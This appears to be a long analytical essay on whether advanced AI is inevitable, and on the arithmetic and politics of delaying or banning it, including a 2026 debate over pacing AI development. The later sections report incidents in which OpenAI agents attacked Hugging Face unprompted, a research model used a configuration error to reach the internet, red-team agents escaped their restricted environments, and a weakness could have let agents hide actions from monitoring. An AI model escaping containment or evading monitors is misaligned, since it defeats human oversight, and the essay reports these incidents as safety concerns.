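Small accidents can add up to large differences in when a technology arrives without changing whether it eventually does. Printers in China used movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it had less effect there, partly because they needed thousands of different characters. It was far more useful in Europe, where printers used an alphabet. The difference in writing systems greatly influenced where and when mass printing developed, but both regions now have it.

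Other critics agree that automation is inevitable but say people still have choices. They say the important question is who will own the machines and receive the income from them. Barnett and colleagues claim that humanity will develop technologies "in roughly the same way" whatever we choose, but none of their evidence is about ownership. The telephone reached both Britain and the United States, but for much of the twentieth century the state ran most of the British network and a private company ran most of the American one.

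The paper also says that "the only real choice" is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to start it. This contradicts its statement that barriers can delay automation, because anyone who can delay it has another choice. The paper's expectation that automation will do enormous good is a reason not to want a delay, but it doesn't show that people are unable to cause one.

Drago objects from the other direction that people who truly believed their cause was inevitable wouldn't need to work for it. He compares Mechanize to Karl Marx, who called revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet to start one. Mechanize has a good answer to this objection. Its essay ends by inviting engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable", and someone can consistently believe an outcome is certain and still work to bring it about sooner.

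### From one developer to all of them

*On Inevitability* questions whether something so centralized can be inevitable. It says the two companies at the frontier of AI are in the same city and must spend hundreds of billions of dollars to make a little progress. The same researchers keep moving from one company to another. Only America and China are in the race, whereas Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all once wanted nuclear weapons, and even North Korea built them. Drago similarly argues that few people have the necessary skills. By his account, Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars and, when the researcher refused, reportedly had to add another half a billion.

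Anthropic's chief executive describes a larger field in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, referring to "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI" (Amodei, 2026). He may be counting something else. Two companies might lead today while a dozen others could reach the same point a few years later. If so, stopping the leaders would delay powerful AI, but preventing it would mean stopping the others too.

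Suppose ten developers are building a powerful AI system and sharing their results. One developer working alone would need 180 months, so together they need 18. If one withdraws, the remaining nine need 20 months. Each of the ten can truthfully say that her withdrawal would delay the system by only two months.

Or suppose the ten work separately. The leader will finish in 18 months, the next in 20, and so on up to 36 for the last. If they withdraw one after another, starting with the leader, each withdrawal again delays arrival by two months.

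| Developers who withdraw | Delay if the ten share the work | Delay if they work separately |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 months | 2 months |
| 2 | 4.5 months | 4 months |
| 5 | 18 months | 10 months |
| 9 | 13.5 years | 18 months |
| 10 | The system never arrives | The system never arrives |

The ten developers could prevent the system by all withdrawing, because nobody would be left to build it, even though any one of them withdrawing alone would only delay it by two months. Multiplying two months by ten would therefore wrongly predict a delay of twenty months.

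Barnett and colleagues move between these two claims by using "we" for different groups. When they write that the only choice is to hasten automation "ourselves" or wait for others, "we" could be a single company. But "we" has to mean everyone when they write that humanity will develop the same technologies "regardless of what choices we make now". Their argument that a country without AI would fall behind is also about one country refusing while others go ahead. If every country refused, none would fall behind the others, though all would give up whatever benefits AI might bring.

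The first of two ways to defend the larger claim is to argue that new developers would replace those who withdrew. If an eleventh company could raise the money and buy the chips, stopping the first ten would only cause a delay. How likely that is depends on what it costs to enter the field and whether governments could block new entrants, so it matters whether *On Inevitability* is right about how concentrated the work is.

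The other defence is that the ten developers would never all agree to stop and keep their word. If each independently has an 80% chance of doing so, the chance that all ten do is about 11%. With two developers it would be 64%. Real decisions aren't independent, since a company is more likely to stop if it can see that its rivals have stopped, and one law can bind many companies at once. But even if agreement is very unlikely, that only supports a forecast that the system will be built. It doesn't show that the ten couldn't prevent it.

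People often apply this second defence to China, saying that if America doesn't build superintelligence, China will. They compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. *On Inevitability* replies that China's leaders can also understand why superintelligence would be catastrophic, and that neither side has an interest in destroying itself.

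If both governments believed this, they wouldn't be in a prisoner's dilemma, because each would rather hold back as long as the other did. Each would still need a way to check on the other. But the reply works only if both governments believe it. A government that expects superintelligence to make it rich and safe, as Barnett and colleagues do, has a reason to build it even if its rival stops.

### What AI companies say about themselves

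In 2019 OpenAI's Sam Altman told the New York Times, "Technology happens because it is possible." He was paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. Lovely responds in the subtitle of his article that technology happens because people make it happen. Supersonic airliners are possible, but airlines stopped flying them in 2003.

In a passage quoted by kouteiheika, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, Anthropic says it may be building one of the most dangerous technologies in history and calls this "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is "coming regardless", it thinks developers focused on safety should be at the frontier instead of leaving it to others.

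This argument can hold even if powerful AI could be prevented. A company deciding whether to withdraw alone only has to consider what would happen if it did, and it may be right that its rivals would carry on. In the example of the ten developers, one of them could reasonably stay if she made the system much safer and brought it forward by only two months. But she would have to count any other ways she sped it up, such as provoking her rivals to spend more, and consider that each of the other nine may also think they are the safe one.

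The same reasoning gives her no grounds to reject an agreement that all ten will stop. All ten could follow that reasoning correctly and still build a system that none of them wanted anyone to build. "If we don't, someone else will" is a reason not to stop alone, and may even be a reason to ask for a law that stops everybody.

Anthropic's language has varied. An earlier statement of its core views forecast that AI's largest effects "could start to arrive soon", perhaps within a decade, and said there was enough evidence to prepare for them. In January 2026, Quartz quoted Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* as saying that humanity was entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". In an endnote, Amodei says he doesn't think "anything more than a few years is possible", because in the longer run China will build its own chips. That limit applies to measures that one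 side imposes on the other, not to what both could do by agreement.

By September, Amodei (2026) was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve AI more slowly, though he writes that not building it would either deprive humanity of its benefits or put it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thinks even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger. He wants companies to admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries to agree on standards and limits, and democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

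Someone who believes that AI will arrive whatever people do can still support this plan, because it is about timing. But the plan requires companies to jointly choose a slower pace, which none of them would choose alone. If they can do that, "coming regardless" can't mean that their joint choices make no difference. It can still mean that authoritarian countries would build AI if democratic ones stopped. That is an argument against democracies stopping alone, and the last part of Amodei's own plan is to seek an agreement with authoritarian countries.

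Some evidence bears on whether such cooperation is likely. TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed with Amodei within hours. But a post doesn't commit anyone to act, and Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* says Musk then added that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold back what they developed. President Trump dismissed the concerns and said that "whoever wins with AI wins". Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* recalls the 1975 Asilomar conference on new DNA technologies and observes that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial ones rarely do.

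Amodei also says that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. Governments can change that obstacle.

### Who gains from calling AI inevitable

Some critics focus on why people call AI inevitable rather than on whether it is. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, says that talk of AGI gives the debate a "veneer of inevitability", leading listeners to conclude that if one company doesn't build it, another will. The institute argues that this helps companies raise money and gives governments an excuse for not regulating the AI that already exists.

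It also offers evidence against the companies' predictions. In the 1980s the American government spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly because it feared that Japan would dominate AI, and the programme failed. In a survey of nearly five hundred AI researchers published in March 2025, 76% thought that scaling up the methods of the time was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This evidence gives reason to doubt that AGI is near, or that a particular method will lead to it, but it doesn't show that people could prevent AGI, since a researcher who expects those methods to fail may expect later ones to succeed.

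*The Compulsory Imaginary* examines the wording of two essays, one by Altman and one by Amodei. Altman writes of "the path to the Intelligence Age", and the paper notes that a path leads to a place that exists before anyone decides to walk there. His summary of decades of research, "deep learning worked", leaves out the people who chose to fund it. The paper argues that such wording narrows the futures people can imagine.

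The evidence is weaker for Amodei's essay. The paper quotes his remark that humanity was already heading somewhere, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". But he was writing about democracy and the rule of law, not AI, and he declined to call even those inevitable. The paper acknowledges that it has no evidence about how readers respond to the essays, and that it isn't trying to show that Altman and Amodei are wrong.

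Other critics deny the claim itself. In an interview for Carnegie Council, the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum argues that technology reflects deliberate human decisions. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) writes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation changes what is profitable for companies to build. He also points out that Anthropic is preparing to go public and boasts of a potential market of $30 trillion.

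An umbrella seller who forecasts rain may be right. Her interest in selling umbrellas is a reason to check the sky rather than take her word for it, but it doesn't make the forecast wrong. Similarly, Mechanize is recruiting engineers, as Drago says, but it has published its argument, so readers can check it without trusting the company. Drago has an interest too, since he co-founded a company that makes the kind of AI he recommends. Motives matter more when listeners have to rely on a speaker's word, for example when a company says that its unreleased research has brought AGI within reach.

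A company's commercial interest in a claim is also poor evidence that the claim is false. Critics say Anthropic benefits when people think AI is unstoppable, because investors want a share of it. An analyst in TheWrap says Anthropic also benefits from calling for a slowdown, because it sells itself on safety. Both may be right, but if a company would profit from either statement, we can't use its profit to judge which one is false.

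Claims that a technology is inevitable can affect whether it arrives. *The Compulsory Imaginary* draws on earlier research suggesting that promises about a technology attract the money, talent and legitimacy that help to fulfil them. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can come true in the same way, by making customers withdraw their savings, although the failure was not inevitable before the rumour started. If AI arrives because enough investors and engineers believed that nobody could stop it, their forecast will have been right, even though people could have prevented AI's arrival.

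## What follows if only the date can be changed

Suppose AI really is coming anyway, and people can change only when it arrives. A fatalist would conclude that there is no point in doing anything about it. Ancient philosophers called this reasoning the *idle argument*, because anyone who accepted it would have no reason to do anything at all. Cicero sets it out in *On Fate*, written in 44 BC, using the example of a sick man:

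1. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If you are fated not to recover, you won't recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. One or the other is fated.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in Athens in the third century BC, believed in fate but rejected this argument. He answered that you may be fated to recover *by* calling a doctor, in which case you are also fated to call one. In another of his examples, Laius can't be fated to father Oedipus whether or not he sleeps with a woman.

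Drago's complaint that Mechanize shouldn't need to work for an inevitable cause is a version of the idle argument. He makes the same complaint about John Calvin, who taught that God decides in advance who will be saved but never stopped preaching. Calvin could have adapted Chrysippus's reply to the idle argument and said that God saves people by having someone preach to them.

Chrysippus's reply works well against fate, but less well against someone who says that AI would arrive under a very wide range of choices. She thinks it would come even without the particular engineers who build it, just as most people with a cold get better without a doctor. If she is right, the first premise is true, and calling a doctor won't affect whether the patient recovers. But a doctor might still make him more comfortable, shorten the illness or stop him from infecting his children, and the idle argument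 works only if none of this matters.

Calling a technology inevitable doesn't have to leave people "blameless" for speeding it up, which is another of Drago's complaints. The man in Bennett's example who fell on a lamp caused its destruction even if it would have broken within the year anyway. Similarly, an engineer who brings a dangerous machine forward by two years can't excuse the deaths it causes in those years by saying that somebody else would have built it later.

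### What a different date changes

Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. The cure may well have been inevitable, but it came too late for his father. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) notes that 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could prevent nearly all of those deaths, about 62 million more people would die for each year of delay. If it killed everyone instead, each year of delay would give everyone another year of life.

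The date also affects what people have time to prepare. A town that can't prevent a flood can still build a wall if the flood comes late enough. The wall only helps if it is finished first, so the order of events can matter more than their dates.

Trying to change that order is called *differential technological development*, a policy Bostrom proposed in the early 2000s. It means speeding up technologies that protect people and slowing down those that endanger them. Suppose a tool for designing dangerous viruses will arrive in 2035, and a cheap detector for those viruses in 2037. If governments slow all of biology by three years, the dates become 2038 and 2040, and the world still spends two years without a detector. If they fund the detector so that it arrives in 2034, they close the gap without delaying the tool. This makes the policy attractive to people who think nobody can stop the dangerous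 technology.

Barnett and colleagues think people can't much change the order in which technologies arrive either, because technologies depend on earlier ones. Drago replies that nobody needs bigger arrows to build bigger shields, and that defences against cyberattacks could come before the attacks. He is right where neither technology depends on the other. But sometimes the same work produces both. An AI system that finds flaws in software can help the software's owner fix them or help a criminal exploit them, so speeding up the defence also speeds up the attack.

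It can also be hard to say which order is better. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, discusses whether to promote brain emulation (copying a human brain in software) so that it comes before other kinds of advanced AI. The guide's answer depends partly on how likely people are to solve the AI control problem, and on whether the two technologies would arrive at about the same time anyway.

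Even if two technologies both eventually arrive, which one comes first can have lasting effects. Drago thinks companies have more reason to build AI that helps workers while ordinary people still have money to spend on it. If machines replace enough workers first, the market for such tools might never develop.

Finally, a delay can change who controls the technology. If one country stops work for two years and its rival carries on, the technology might be delayed by only six months but arrive in the rival country instead. Karpf raises the same issue about companies. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he doesn't think the industry should police itself, and he points out that Amodei's company is currently winning. A slowdown that kept companies in their current positions would benefit whichever one was ahead.

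### When is a year of delay worth it?

Barnett and colleagues think people should speed up AI because it could bring cures that greatly extend the lives of billions of people now alive. They admit that someone might want to delay AI to keep human work relevant for longer, but think the benefits of automation outweigh this.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom gave a much larger reason for speed. A civilisation that spread through space could use the energy of stars to support enormous numbers of people, and the stars are already burning, so each year of delay wastes some of that energy. But Bostrom concluded that safety matters more than speed, because extinction would waste everything the future could contain, and a delay only a small part of it. If a civilisation could last a billion years, reducing the risk of losing it by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million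 years.

The same calculation works for smaller stakes. Suppose each year of delay cuts the risk of disaster by half a percentage point but gives up one year of benefits. If $B$ is the number of years of benefits that a disaster would destroy, a year of delay is worthwhile when $0.005 \times B$ is greater than one.

| Years of benefits at stake | Expected gain from a year's delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|
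| 50 | A quarter of a year | 1 year |
| 200 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 1,000 | 5 years | 1 year |

So two people can agree about the risk and how quickly it is falling, and still disagree about whether to wait. Someone thinking about the next fifty years should want to go ahead, while someone thinking about the next thousand should want to wait.

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist, which makes him much less patient. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average. He thinks that superintelligence, if it went well, could reduce everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Anyone who dies during a year of delay never gets these benefits, so the loss from delay is larger than the one year given by the rule above, which puts the gain at seven years.

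Suppose that launching superintelligence today would carry a 20% risk of killing everyone. If the death rate is constant, as in Bostrom's model, about 25 of every 1,000 people would die during a year of waiting, and on average 20 of those 25 would have survived a launch today. Cutting the risk by half a percentage point would save only five people per 1,000 on average. Waiting a year would have to cut the risk by about two points to be worth it.

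This result depends heavily on the death rate. Fewer than one person in 40 will die next year, even though people have an average of 40 years left, because most are still fairly young. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to seven or eight people in a thousand per year. At that rate, waiting loses about six lives to save five, which is nearly even.

Bostrom also compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Launching it increases average life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97%, because a 3% chance of living another 1,400 years averages 42 years, and people have only 40 left without it. Few people would take a pill with those odds. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. He also uses models in which each additional year of life counts for less, and still finds that high risks are often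 worth taking.

In his model, launching as soon as possible is usually best if the risk starts low, but if it starts higher, the best delay is typically a few years. People who care less about the distant future should often wait longer, because they have less to gain from the extra centuries. In many of the cases he considers, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

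In his introduction to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he left out other important factors, including the risk to future generations. A reply in the LessWrong discussion of the paper, apparently by him, adds that he wouldn't argue that considering only existing people is correct. So the paper answers a different question and doesn't withdraw his earlier conclusion.

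Some of the people who are supposed to benefit from faster AI development don't want it. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65.

Who chooses the date also matters. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more. A head of state dying of cancer, for example, has much more to gain from an early launch than his grandchildren do.

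### Delay may not make AI safer

All of these calculations assume that the risk falls during the delay, which happens only if people use the time to reduce it. If a year of delay has a 50% chance of cutting the risk by half a percentage point and a 50% chance of doing nothing, it is worthwhile only when more than 400 years of benefits are at stake. If it is as likely to raise the risk by half a point as to cut it by half a point, the expected reduction in risk is zero.

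A delay could raise the risk if careful developers stop and careless ones catch up. People also face other dangers while they wait, such as wars and engineered diseases. Bostrom describes a model by Binder in which the best time to launch is when another year of safety work would reduce the risk from AI by no more than the risk of waiting that year.

In Bostrom's model, the longest delays make sense when safety improves at a moderate rate. If it improves very quickly, a short wait is enough. If it hardly improves at all, waiting achieves little, so it is usually better to launch early. But if the risk is extremely high and isn't falling, the best choice in the model is never to launch. People who can change only the date don't have that option, though they could try to keep postponing the launch.

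### When repeated delay amounts to prevention

Suppose governments ban a technology, and the ban has a 10% chance of lapsing in each decade. The chance that it lasts $n$ decades is $0.9^n$, which falls to 50% after about 66 years. The chance that it lasts a century is 35%, and the chance that it lasts two centuries is 12%.

If the risk of lapsing never changes, the ban is practically certain to fail eventually, as Bostrom's completion conjecture implies. But a forty-year-old who lives to eighty has a 66% chance of dying before the ban lapses, in which case it will have prevented the technology for her whole lifetime.

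A ban could last 66 years without anyone planning for it to last that long. Governments could adopt a ten-year ban and decide whether to renew it each time it expires. If the probability of renewal is 90% each time, the ban has the same chance of lasting that long. As Schaffer's account of delay suggests, each postponement gives people time to arrange another.

The risk of lapsing may also change over time:

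- If people get used to the ban and the 10% risk halves every decade, the ban has about an 81% chance of never lapsing.
- If the technology gets easier to build and the risk doubles every decade, the ban has only a 43% chance of lasting thirty years.

The second is a serious problem for a ban on AI if computing power keeps getting cheaper, because the ban would probably have to become stricter to stay equally effective.

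People who support a ban may not want it to last forever. Bostrom says that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, propose a treaty of unlimited duration but seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay. Someone who never wants superintelligence could support the same treaty, and would disagree with them only when somebody proposed to end it.

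### The 2026 debate about pacing

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies signed a public statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. A copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) had 1,134 signatories on 28 July, 267 of them anonymous.

Amodei used the same phrase in September, when he asked for "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability. In January he had called humanity's passage through this period inevitable. He had also warned that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). These positions are consistent, because someone who thinks a dangerous period is unavoidable can still want to go through it slowly.

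He said he had changed his mind about the pace because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6–12 months, a more capable group could take over the entire internet.

Amodei says a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. That year's AI models couldn't deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so studying them to learn about such dangers would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Bostrom's "swift to harbor, slow to berth" expresses the same idea. The argument is a good reason to save some of the delay for later, but Amodei probably takes it too far. OpenAI's boat-racing system was much simpler than the 2023 models, and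 researchers still learned something from it that applies to current AI.

A two-year delay that cut the risk by five percentage points would be worth it if more than 40 years of benefits were at stake. Amodei gives no figure for the reduction he expects.

The two governments whose help he most needed opposed the proposal. President Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's side called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", and that the state newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to shut China out of global AI governance. These objections are about who would control AI, and neither government claimed that a slowdown was impossible.

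#### What the pauses achieved

OpenAI had already stopped training its GPT-6 Astra model for a little over two weeks that summer, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. In September it paused again after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

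During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some of them reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and tightened its network restrictions. So even a very short delay can make AI safer when people know what to look for.

It didn't settle whether OpenAI's systems were secure. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found several other weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't checked the fixes. Fixing such weaknesses is also much easier than making sure that an AI system won't try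 to exploit them.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. After training a model that advances the frontier, it would also wait 14 days before using that model to improve future ones. He wants a law requiring all companies to wait 60 to 90 days. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 employees from improving its models' capabilities to safety and security work. That may matter as much as the delay, since the extra time is useful only if people are available to do that work.

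The next day, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimated how far these measures would move the dates. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which has built a model of AI progress.

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5–5 months later |

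The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because other research continues during the six weeks. Similarly, a builder who waits six weeks for roof tiles may finish only a few days late if he can wire the house in the meantime.

These are medians from a highly uncertain model, and they assume that companies apply the waiting periods consistently. Even so, the estimated delays are far shorter than the year or two that Amodei asked for. Repeating a delay doesn't always amount to prevention, since a 14-day wait after every new AI model may add up to only a month.

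#### How long would be enough?

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks such a slowdown would probably need an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America was serious, and then try to negotiate. If negotiations failed, he would resume as slowly as America could without losing to China. Daniel Kokotajlo's *AI 2040: Plan A* sets out a longer plan for delaying superintelligence. He discusses it on a podcast listed in Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia*.

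Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His November essay gives three reasons: authoritarian states might build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. His answer would help separate these reasons, because a universal pause would stop authoritarian states from getting ahead but would still delay the benefits. If Amodei would still oppose it, he objects mainly because he thinks a pause is undesirable, rather than because he thinks it is infeasible.

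OpenAI's leaders have proposed a different kind of delay. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Sam Altman took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed for slowing AI, but expresses doubt that all the leading developers will easily agree on one. In November, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree not to make their models more capable than a certain level until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. One measure of capability would be *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Altman supported the idea, saying that the limits "can increase over time" as people become more confident in safety measures (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

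A limit of this kind has no fixed end date. If researchers reach the required understanding in six months, it delays developers by six months. If they never reach it, the limit prevents more capable AI for as long as everyone obeys it. Two companies could sign the same agreement while one expects a short delay and the other expects a permanent ban. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Pachocki hasn't said what the first limit should be or when it should start.
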